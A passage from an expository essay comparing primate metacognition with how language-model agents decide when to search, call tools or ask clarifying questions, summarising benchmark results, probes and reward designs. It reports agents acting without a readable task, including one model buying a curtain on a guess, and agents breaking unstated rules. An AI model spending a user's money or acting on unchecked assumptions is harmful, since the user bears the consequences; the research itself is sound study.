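GPT-5.5 is harder to assess. Forcing it to search raised its average score by only 0.01, because some answers improved and others got worse by nearly as much. Letting it choose when to search gained nothing, while the best choices in hindsight would have gained 0.09. Some of that gap reflects luck rather than poor decisions, because the hindsight figure always takes the higher of two scores. GPT-5.5's answers and the judge's marks vary from one attempt to the next, so taking the higher score would show a gain even if searching made no real difference.

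*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) more directly parallels the comparison between seen and unseen trials. The researchers gave four small open models 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times without search. If it made even one mistake on a question, the researchers counted it as needing to search for that question. They then gave each model a search tool and recorded whether it searched.

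Cheng and colleagues report that models' need to search and their decision to search disagreed on 31–42% of questions, but this figure is a weak measure of selectivity. Each model needed to search on only 26–31% of the questions, so all four would have had fewer disagreements if they had never searched. Comparing search rates, calculated from the published counts, is more informative.

| | Questions on which it needed to search | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed |
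|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 26% | 17% |

All four models searched more often when they needed to, but the differences were small, and Qwen3-4B's could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). The Japanese macaques were more selective, looking on 82% of unseen trials and 44% of seen ones.

These results are far from GPT-5 mini's 92% and 1%, perhaps because GPT-5 mini is better at deciding when to search than the four small open models. But the news questions were also easy to recognize, whereas the wording of TruthfulQA questions, as Cheng and colleagues point out, gives little indication of which ones a model will get wrong. GPT-5 mini might therefore do worse on questions that all look alike.

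TruthfulQA may also be an especially hard test of knowing one's ignorance, because popular misconceptions provide ready answers to its questions. A model with such an answer may not search, for the same sort of reason that young children mistake a guess for knowledge. The definition of need is also strict. A model that is right nine times out of ten has little to gain from searching, so it may be sensible not to search on some of the questions in the second column.

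*Search2Skill* (2026) found larger differences on science questions, where four Qwen3 models started an external search 27–36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right. This suggests that the models could partly anticipate their failures, but they gave their final answers after any searching, so the searches themselves affected which questions ended up in each group. A successful search would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a misleading search could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Grouping questions by closed-book accuracy, which is measured without search, avoids this problem.

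Models are also not very selective with other tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models used tools on school mathematics problems that each model usually solved unaided and on those it usually failed. Gemini 3 Pro used tools 0.86 times per problem on the easy ones and 0.88 times on the hard ones. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 0.10 to 0.20, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.44 to 0.33. In a separate test, the researchers estimated models' unaided accuracy from 1,024 attempts at each problem and found that tool use did not consistently fall as accuracy rose.

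Some unneeded calls could be double-checking, as in the passport effect. But in these experiments, the stakes were the same for every problem. To test for the effect, researchers would have to vary the penalty for a wrong answer on questions that a model reliably gets right.

### Making a search more expensive

When Call angled the tubes to make looking harder, his apes mostly skipped the looks they didn't need. Researchers can do something similar by telling a model that tools are expensive. Sun and colleagues tested six open models on calculation, factual knowledge and following long procedures, with tasks at three levels of difficulty. With neutral instructions, the models called tools very often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

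When the instructions described tools as expensive, Llama-3.3-70B made 0.51 fewer calls per easy task and 0.34 fewer per hard task, and lost almost no accuracy. This resembles the apes' behaviour, although a model that makes two calls per easy task can cut one just by not repeating itself. Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-4B lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that it cut.

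Sun and colleagues conclude that such instructions reduce tool use indiscriminately. The models made fewer calls at every level of difficulty, including on tasks they could rarely do unaided. This is better evidence than the difference in accuracy, which doesn't prove the conclusion by itself because skipping a useful call always does more damage on a hard task.

Wu and colleagues gave models a fixed budget and a price for each search call. The models responded unevenly to the price and often exceeded the budget, even when they were shown how many calls they had left. When calls were limited, the models were also poor at saving them for the questions where searching would help most.

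### What internal states predict

Researchers can examine the internals of an open model for signs that it needs a tool, including signs that don't appear in its behaviour. As the model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool.

Such probes work fairly well. Sun and colleagues' probes, which used the model's hidden states before it wrote anything, scored 0.89–0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues trained a similar classifier for their six open models. For most of them, it predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than the model itself did when asked. The models' answers also didn't reliably predict whether they would search. GPT-5.5 searched on some questions for which it had said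 it needed no help.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool can change whether it searches, which is the behaviour researchers want to explain. When Cheng and colleagues made models say whether a tool was necessary before answering, the models changed their decision about searching on 21–35% of TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any of the 817 questions, and then never searched. What a model reports seems to affect what it does here, and, as with children, the report depends partly on how someone asks.

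Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Just before the model started to write, the two directions were almost at right angles, so moving a hidden state along one direction hardly changed the other probe's reading. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model has the information that it needs help but doesn't use it to make a call.

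In a further experiment, the harness forced a search when the first probe predicted that one was needed and prevented one otherwise. On new TruthfulQA questions, this reduced the disagreement between need and action from 30% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The angle between the probes is weaker evidence of a gap. A hidden state in these models contains thousands of numbers, and the researchers trained each probe on fewer than 600 TruthfulQA questions. Two probes trained on so little data can point in very different directions even if need and action are related. The need probe was also less accurate on these questions than on arithmetic, which makes its direction less certain.

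It is also doubtful whether the probes detect knowledge of ignorance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the need for a tool is easier to detect in arithmetic because harder sums look harder. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting large numbers or an obscure name, which are features of the question rather than of what the model knows. Sun and colleagues' probes still worked when tested on only easy or only hard tasks, so they weren't just detecting which of the three difficulty levels a task belonged to. But each level included many types of task, and some types may have been harder than others for a given model, so the probes could have been detecting the type of task.

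Comparing models on the same questions would help to separate these possibilities. If one model can answer a question and another can't, the question's wording can't explain why only the second one searches. If each model searched mainly on the questions it failed, it would have to be using something about its own information. Cheng and colleagues' models did fail on different questions, so their data would allow this test, but the published totals treat each model separately. Even a positive result would be compatible with a first-order explanation, since a model might search because no answer stands out, without representing that it doesn't know.

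According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), the harness's instructions give a model a default tendency to call a tool, and the meaning of the request can suppress that tendency. This is almost the reverse of response competition in apes, where the default is to reach and the ape looks when that urge is weak. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that the hidden state behind a choice of tool also changes with the list of available tools, even when the request stays the same. Both findings suggest that whether a model calls a tool depends on the setting as well as on what the model knows.

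Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and may write that they don't know something and should look it up. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines whether the hidden state already contains the decision to call a tool before this reasoning begins, and how the reasoning changes when researchers alter that state. The paper raises the possibility that the written reasons justify a choice the model has already made. Carruthers and Williams make a similar claim about people's explanations of why they looked for information.

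## When agents ask about a task that leaves something out

An agent searches the web for published facts, but when it asks its user a clarifying question, it usually needs a fact that only the user has, such as which of two sales files to use or what colour to make the headings in a spreadsheet. To ask sensibly, it has to notice a gap in its instructions rather than in what it learned from its training text.

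Asking is in one way easier to study than searching, because researchers can only estimate what a model learned in training, but they can remove a detail from a task and know exactly what is missing. The complete and incomplete versions of a task resemble the seen and unseen trials in the tube task. An agent that can tell when it needs help should ask about the incomplete version but not the complete one, and should do better once it has an answer.

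A weakness of this comparison is that anyone who reads the instructions can see what is missing, so the gap is a public cue, like the screen. A request to change the colour of some cells normally names a colour, and an agent might ask only because this request looks unusual, in which case it would be monitoring the text rather than its own knowledge.

### Acting without a task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with the task description entirely replaced by "xxxx". The tests used 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three simulated settings, where agents do household chores (ALFWorld), carry out simple experiments (ScienceWorld) or buy things online (WebShop). The models could still see the earlier actions and the current situation, and the instructions let them either act or ask the user a question. Five models each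 gave ten responses at every moment.

The table shows how often each of three models acted without asking what the task was, as a percentage of its responses. It separates moments when the earlier actions suggested a next step from moments when they left it open. For example, an agent that has carried a phone to a closed safe will probably open the safe, but an agent that has only picked up the phone could take it anywhere.

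| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All moments** | | | |
| ALFWorld | 81.3 | 72.8 | 91.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7 | 41.9 | 91.8 |
| WebShop | 94.6 | 96.0 | 99.2 |
| **Next step suggested** | | | |
| ALFWorld | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2 | 58.4 | 97.2 |
| WebShop | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| **Next step left open** | | | |
| ALFWorld | 28.9 | 14.3 | 76.9 |
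| ScienceWorld | 1.8 | 13.9 | 87.5 |
| WebShop | 89.2 | 92.2 | 99.2 |

The lower figures for ScienceWorld may partly reflect how easy it is to ask there. ScienceWorld has a built-in command for requesting the task, which Liu and colleagues counted as asking. Across the five models, this command accounted for more requests than ordinary questions did in all three settings combined.

The task was equally unreadable throughout, so a model that asked only because it had no goal should have asked about equally often whether or not the next step was obvious. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek asked much more often when no step was obvious, at least in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. This resembles response competition in apes, except that the models ask where the apes look.

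An explanation more favourable to the models is that the earlier actions were evidence of what the user wanted, because the agent that took them knew the task. If it carried a phone to a safe, the user probably wanted the phone in the safe. Liu and colleagues removed explicit statements of the task but left clues like these. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus saw that an earlier action had selected a grey curtain. It noted that the user's goal was missing, reasoned that the user must want grey ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought the curtain. This is a reasonable guess, but a careful assistant would have checked before spending the user's money.

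Other models also acknowledged the gap and carried on. DeepSeek acknowledged it in 92–96% of the responses in which it acted, depending on the setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1–3%. These figures are hard to compare because DeepSeek's visible reasoning had a median length of 3,056 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's had a median of 106. DeepSeek's responses show that a model can describe a gap in its instructions without asking about it, much as Mistral Small chose "not enough information" without searching.

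Liu and colleagues suggest that training encourages this behaviour. A model that learns by imitating recorded tasks can often predict the next action from the previous ones, without using the task description. They gave seven smaller models a readable new task for which the recorded next action was wrong. Before training on recorded tasks, the models repeated the wrong action in at most 10% of responses. After training, the rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting, including from 3% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld.

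### When asking would help

The placeholder experiment doesn't show whether asking would have improved the results, because each model gave only one response at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore had agents work through whole tasks with descriptions that were incomplete or contradictory but still readable. In one condition, an agent that asked a relevant question received the full description, while in another, the agent could not ask.

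In ALFWorld, the researchers shortened requests such as "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked about them. It succeeded on 90% of these tasks, compared with 95% when it had the full description, so it had little reason to ask. In ScienceWorld, the researchers removed details that are harder to guess, such as which of two boxes to use for a substance with a high melting point. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the full description on 21% of these tasks. It succeeded on 35% when it could not ask, 52% when it could, and 84% when it had the full description from the start.

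These results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol asks more when it can't guess what is missing, although ScienceWorld's built-in command may also have prompted it to ask. It clearly helped to ask, but the model didn't do so often enough. It failed 62 ScienceWorld tasks with the incomplete description that it had completed with the full one, and in 59 of those failures it had asked nothing. Agents could also ask when they had the full description, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often agents did, so the study can't show that they ask less when nothing is missing.

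### Gaps that prompt questions

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling meetings and repairing software, and six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were either unclear or missing. In one task, the complete version asked for the number of lines in a file. The version with an unclear goal asked for "a suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal named the file without requesting anything.

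Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the rules in the complete version, including any it had not seen. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on complete tasks. The table gives percentages of runs on incomplete tasks.

| | Asked | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
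|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unclear | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context unclear | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules unclear | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Rules missing | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was unclear. With an unclear goal, an agent still has something plausible to do, just as a young child who has seen two toys can make a guess and mistake it for knowledge.

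Agents asked the fewest questions when a rule was missing, probably because a missing rule doesn't stop them from finishing. They finished 77.5% of these tasks but broke at least one unstated rule every time. This is weak evidence that they failed to notice their ignorance, because the instructions sometimes encouraged the mistake. The complete version of one scheduling task prohibited agents from opening protected profiles and validation files. The version without this rule told them to use any such material "that appears useful", so an agent that followed the instruction had no obvious reason to ask for permission.

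The evidence that agents ask less about complete tasks is limited but encouraging. Huang and colleagues give no average request rate for complete tasks, but they report results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in OpenAI's Codex harness. When the goal was missing, this pairing asked a question and left the task unfinished, without breaking a rule, in 55 of 141 runs, compared with one of 141 runs on complete tasks. But agents in a harness called NullClaw must still have asked in at least 6% of runs on complete tasks, because their rate was 6.3 percentage points above the average for the other three harnesses.

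Nobody answered any of the questions, so the last column is only an estimate. For each run that contained a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result for the same model and harness on the complete task. This assumes that an answer would have supplied everything missing and that the agent had done nothing wrong before asking. The estimated gain was largest when the goal was missing, but even then, runs with questions accounted for only 37% of the failures that complete instructions would have been expected to prevent.

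Because the agents' questions go unanswered, it is also hard to tell whether they asked on the tasks they would otherwise have failed. An agent that asks and waits for a reply will fail for that reason alone. Studies that group searches by whether the final answer was correct have the same problem.

### The same model in different harnesses

Huang and colleagues found that how often a model asked depended heavily on the harness, and this is their most important result for interpreting the questions. The table gives the percentage of runs on incomplete tasks in which each model asked, averaged over the six kinds of gap.

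| | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 |

The average rates for the four harnesses had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the five models. But without NullClaw, the standard deviations are 0.9 for harnesses and 2.7 for models, so the results don't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

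DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more with OpenClaw than with NullClaw. Someone who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only in OpenClaw might conclude that it can't tell when its instructions are incomplete, although it often asks in NullClaw. Huang and colleagues don't identify which part of NullClaw makes the difference. The harnesses differ in the instructions and context they supply, and in settings such as whether they keep a memory between tasks.

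### Questions that receive an answer

In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing information. The researchers made 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two details from existing tests of tool use, office work and code repair. They then ran agents on these tasks and called an omission outcome-critical if the agents always failed without the missing detail, and benign if they reliably succeeded anyway.

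The table covers three of the four models that Pu and colleagues tested on all three kinds of work. All of them now have newer versions. The lower half shows how much the option to ask changed the percentage of tasks each model completed at least once in three attempts.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts with a question (%)** | | | |
| Tool use | 97 | 73 | 50 |
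| Office work | 87 | 79 | 32 |
| Code repair | 81 | 11 | 0 |
| **Change in success (percentage points)** | | | |
| Tool use | +32 | +32 | +21 |
| Office work | +6.5 | +5.9 | +4.2 |
| Code repair | +22 | 0 | −1 |

Asking often helped a great deal, but asking more often didn't always help more. On tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 while asking in fewer attempts. On code repair, Claude lost a lot by not asking. When Pu and colleagues removed a detail critical to the outcome, its success rate fell from 96% to 45%, and the option to ask raised it only to 48%. On the same tasks, that option raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 0% to 71%.

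The benign tasks are the closest to complete ones in these results, because an agent can do them without help. In a separate comparison on office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts when the missing detail was outcome-critical and 58% when it was benign. This is the right direction for selective asking, but the difference is modest and there were only 15 benign tasks. The difference reversed when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to make an explicit plan first. It then asked in 77% of attempts on the outcome-critical tasks and 88% on the benign ones.

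### Making questions seem more costly

Call's apes mostly gave up unnecessary looks when looking took more effort. Pu and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding a note about the user to its instructions. Across 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Claude asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor waiting to answer, 241 when it described someone busy with other work but available, and 124 when it described a very busy executive. Without a note, it asked 186.

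Claude asked 53% fewer questions with the executive note than with the supervisor note. The benefit of asking, measured by the share of each task's checks that Claude passed, fell by only 35%, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. Claude seems to have dropped its less useful questions first, though it also dropped some that would have helped.

However, the notes differed in more than how burdensome a question would be. The note about the executive included instructions to interrupt only to avoid a factual error and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The note about the supervisor included an instruction not to guess. Claude therefore had some guidance on which questions to skip, whereas an ape facing an angled tube has to work out for itself which looks to skip.

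Pu and colleagues also report that Claude asked an average of 0.99 questions per attempt when the detail was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was benign and the user was the executive. These two conditions differ in both the importance of the detail and the note, so the averages don't show how much each contributed. The parallel to Call's result would be closer if questions about benign details fell by a larger proportion than questions about outcome-critical ones.

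### When the question comes

An agent could ask before it starts if it compares its instructions with what the task requires. If it asks only when it gets stuck, it may have noticed the obstacle rather than the missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how much this timing matters in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the LHAW tasks. They prevented agents from asking and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. The table gives average success rates on the tool-use tasks, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

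| Information supplied | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A late answer about the goal hardly helped, presumably because the agent had already done most of its work on the wrong thing. But on code repair, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the expected actions succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. This result, from Gulati and colleagues, contradicts their own claim that any kind of information does more harm than good if it arrives after the midpoint.

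The researchers then gave three models office tasks with missing information and let them decide whether and when to ask questions. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its work, and Claude halfway through. These questions came too late to help much when the goal was missing. The timing may have been more sensible when the data source was missing, since an agent can look through the available files before asking.

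All 300 sessions had something missing, so the three rates don't show whether the models asked selectively. Gemini's 0% could mean it noticed nothing, and GPT-5.2's 52% could come from a habit of asking about half the time. The timing experiment measures the value of information that arrives unprompted, not how much the models gained from their own questions.

### Instructions to work alone

The same three models had asked much more often in Pu and colleagues' office tasks, at 87%, 79% and 32%. Gulati and colleagues drew their tasks from the same collection and also gave the models a tool for asking a simulated user. Gulati and colleagues used only seven underlying tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ask rate was 79% in one study and 23% in the other, so it is clearly not a fixed property of the model.

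A model may ask less often partly because its instructions or harness lead it to expect no reply. A developer who wants an agent to work overnight has good reason to tell it not to stop for questions. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in a non-interactive mode, with no person taking part. A model that recognized missing information in this setting might still do best to make a reasonable guess, since waiting would leave the work unfinished.

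The earlier rule for when a look is worth its cost shows why. Suppose an agent would choose correctly without help with probability *p*, success is worth *V*, a question costs *c*, and someone answers with probability *q*. If an answer always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 10 and *c* = 1, the agent should ask only if the chance of an answer is above 20%. If nobody is there to answer, it should never ask, however little it knows. An ape has the same reason not to look into a tube it knows is closed.

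This can't explain every failure to ask in these studies. Liu and colleagues told their models they could ask, and GPT-5.6 Sol still usually acted without a readable task in two of the three settings. But the researchers kept each setting's original instructions, which were written for agents that act. In WebShop, these included a step limit and twelve shopping guidelines, so even here the models had some encouragement to carry on.

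An agent told to work alone may notice a gap in its instructions without asking about it. Researchers could test for this, for example, by having the agent finish the job and then list the assumptions it made. If it listed an assumption about the missing colour or file when the instructions were incomplete, and listed nothing when they were complete, its failure to ask would not mean that it had overlooked the gap.

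## How training to search and ask changes the evidence

A monkey that has had hundreds of trials with the tubes may have learned when looking helps, and many language model agents have had far more practice. Developers train models to search or ask questions by rewarding some decisions and not others. This can make an agent more selective about when it searches or asks without making it better at recognising what it knows, so its behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing what its developers rewarded.

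### What the reward teaches

Most of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the model makes several attempts at the same question. The training program scores each attempt, compares the score with the group's average, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Search-R1, a search agent, was trained with a simple score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

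Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question. In three it searches and gets the answer right. In the other two it answers from memory, once correctly and once wrongly. The average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The program measures each attempt by its distance from the average in standard deviations:

correct answers: (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5

wrong answer: (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2

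The program reinforces the three searches exactly as much as the correct answer from memory, and strongly discourages the wrong guess. If the model can recall the answer so reliably that all five attempts succeed, no attempt scores above average, so training doesn't teach it whether its searches were necessary.

Developers can discourage needless searches by subtracting a penalty *c* from the model's reward for each one. If the model would be right with probability *p* from memory and *s* after a search, then searching gives a higher average reward when *s* − *p* > *c*. This is the earlier rule for when to look, except that a search can fail. The table shows which action gives the higher average reward for three kinds of fact.

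| | Right from memory | Right after a search | No charge | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.90 | 0.95 | Search | Answer | Answer |
| Half-remembered fact | 0.50 | 0.85 | Search | Search | Search |
| Obscure fact | 0.05 | 0.25 | Search | Search | Answer |

If searching carries no penalty, the model should over-search, looking up even what it almost certainly knows. With the highest search penalty, it should under-search, guessing at the obscure fact even though it will be wrong 19 times out of 20, because a search rarely helps and a wrong answer carries no penalty. A model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities would over-search or under-search if its developers chose the reward badly, so neither behavior is good evidence that a trained model can't tell what it knows.

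Real agents both over-search and under-search. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) broke the work of two trained agents into steps and found that Search-R1 could have answered without searching in 27.7% of the steps where it searched, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. In the steps where they didn't search, Search-R1 made errors 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%. These error rates probably overstate under-search, since searching would not have prevented every error.

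*SAAS* (2026) lists several attempts to design a better reward, including one called IKEA that encourages a model to search only when its own knowledge is insufficient.

### Rewarding agreement between belief and action

In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a model for acting on its own belief about whether it can answer. They trained two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using passages from Wikipedia.

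At each turn, the harness proposes either searching or answering, chosen at random, and the model has to consider in writing whether the proposal is right before it decides. Separately, the training program shows the same model the same question and search results, and tells it to respond only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer confidently. The program does not wait for a reply but reads off the probability of each word. The belief score is

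*b* = P(Yes) − P(No),

which runs from −1 to 1. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.2, for example, *b* is −0.6, and the program takes the model to believe that it needs more information.

A turn counts as consistent if *b* is positive and the model answers, or if *b* is negative and it searches. The reward for the whole attempt is

correctness × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent turns),

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose the model starts with a score of −0.6, searches, reads something that raises its score to 0.6, and then answers correctly. Both turns are consistent, so it earns 1.1. If it searches once more before answering, with its score still at 0.6, only two of its three turns are consistent and it earns about 1.07. A lucky guess on the first turn earns 1, and a wrong answer always earns nothing. When Qi and colleagues let wrong answers earn the consistency bonus too, the smaller model's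 accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, and it searched little more than once per question.

They compared their method with three others. Search-R1 rewards only correct answers. HiPRAG also uses other language models to judge whether the agent searched too much or too little, and GiGPO gives credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts. The table shows averages over seven question sets, two of which supplied the training questions.

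| | Accuracy, smaller model | Searches per question | Accuracy, larger model | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

GiGPO is the fairest comparison, because the researchers ran it themselves but took the Search-R1 and HiPRAG results from another paper. MetaRAG was 1.9 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GiGPO, but it also searched more. Some of this lead may be due to chance, because the smaller model's accuracy moved irregularly between 39.8% and 41.9% when the researchers varied the size of the consistency bonus.

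The effect of the bonus itself is clearer. Without it, the smaller model was right 41.9% of the time and searched 2.14 times per question, so the bonus removed a quarter of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy. The next table breaks this reduction down by question set. Questions in the first three sets mostly need one fact, while those in the other four require the model to combine several.

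| Searches per question, smaller model | MetaRAG without the bonus | MetaRAG | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.03 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| PopQA | 2.08 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| HotpotQA | 2.12 | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| 2Wiki | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Bamboogle | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| MuSiQue | 2.34 | 2.24 | 1.81 |

Without the bonus, the model searched about twice on every type of question, much like the apes that searched the same way whatever they found. With the bonus, searches fell by about 40% on single-fact questions and by 4–25% on the others. A model that consulted its own belief would behave like this, but so would one that had learned to recognize questions that need several facts. Training with GiGPO produced much the same pattern without measuring the model's beliefs.

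Qi and colleagues also checked whether their smaller model stopped searching too soon. They used another language model, GLM-5.1, to assess whether the agent should have searched again before answering, based on its final answer and the passages it had retrieved. GLM-5.1 classified 30.1% of MetaRAG's answers and 35.6% of GiGPO's as needing another search. This check is useful because GLM-5.1 wasn't given the belief scores. However, any agent that searches more in general should stop too soon less often.

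A further difficulty is that agreement can increase in two ways. The model may start to act on its beliefs, or its replies to the yes/no question may shift to match its new behavior. The program rewards only the actions, but the same network produces both the actions and the replies, so training one can change the other.

### Other ways to train the decision

Wu, Zhang and colleagues used a different sign of confidence. Their program finds the word in each search request to which the model gave the lowest probability. An attempt that includes a search earns a reward only if the answer is correct and this probability is above 0.4. Compared with further training on correctness alone, this reduced over-search slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps, and errors in steps without a search from 42.0% to 34.7%. But the probability of a search request is a poor measure of whether the model needs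 to search. In their example, the model copies the user's question as its search request, which it can do confidently whether or not it knows the answer. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 35.7% accuracy with 2.15 searches per question, well behind MetaRAG.

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained agents on worked examples instead of rewards. GPT-4o split each question into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and wrote a justification. The examples covered mathematics, facts that change over time, and users' unstated preferences. After training, the agents used tools 24% less on average and performed better on most measures.

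Five models learned from these labels, although models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters have different knowledge. The models therefore couldn't learn from the labels where their own knowledge ended. They could learn rules that suit most models, such as searching for a company's newest product but not for the name of its chief executive. The researchers also discarded every question that needed no tool. On questions about changing facts, all five trained agents made almost exactly one search per question, which Qian and colleagues call near-optimal. Each of these questions included a fast-changing fact, so an agent that always searched once would have done the same.

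In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged. They compared its hidden states under instructions to show strong or weak metacognition, and used the main difference as a probe. The model first output an answer on whether a request needed a tool, and the harness accepted or reversed this answer based on the probe's reading. On a test of whether user requests needed a tool, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's decisions from 58% to 74%.

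The probe added much less when the decision was whether to search. Llama's own replies were right 63% of the time. A better cut-off for the probability of "Yes" raised this to 75%, and the probe reached 76%. The questions that needed no search were about common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, and the others were about recent news, so their wording alone could distinguish most of them. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because it had more recent information and so searched less. If they are right, GPT-4 Turbo lost points for not searching for things it already knew.

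### Training a model to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used reinforcement learning to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask clarifying questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent tried to repair the code. A simulated user answered from the complete report.

The reward was the average of four scores. Rewarding successful repairs directly would have meant running the repair agent after every training attempt, which would have taken too much computing. The first score penalized questions that the report already answered, and the second penalized questions generic enough to fit any report. The third was the share of questions that the complete report could answer. The fourth gave more credit for asking about the kinds of information that had mattered most in earlier tests, especially error messages.

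The repair agent succeeded on 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports when no questions were asked, and on 41.6% when it was given the complete versions. CLARITI's questions raised the success rate to 36.8%, about the same as GPT-5's (35.6%), but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Without the score for answerable questions in training, the success rate fell to 24.4%. Asking users for something they can't know yields no information, so CLARITI had to learn which questions they could answer.

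This is good evidence that training can improve the questions a model asks, but weak evidence that the model knows what information it lacks. Training on the fourth score directly taught CLARITI which kinds of question earn a reward. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint was probably a by-product of the penalties for bad questions. Every report in the evaluation was missing something, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would ask less about a complete report.

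### Self-knowledge or a rule about questions

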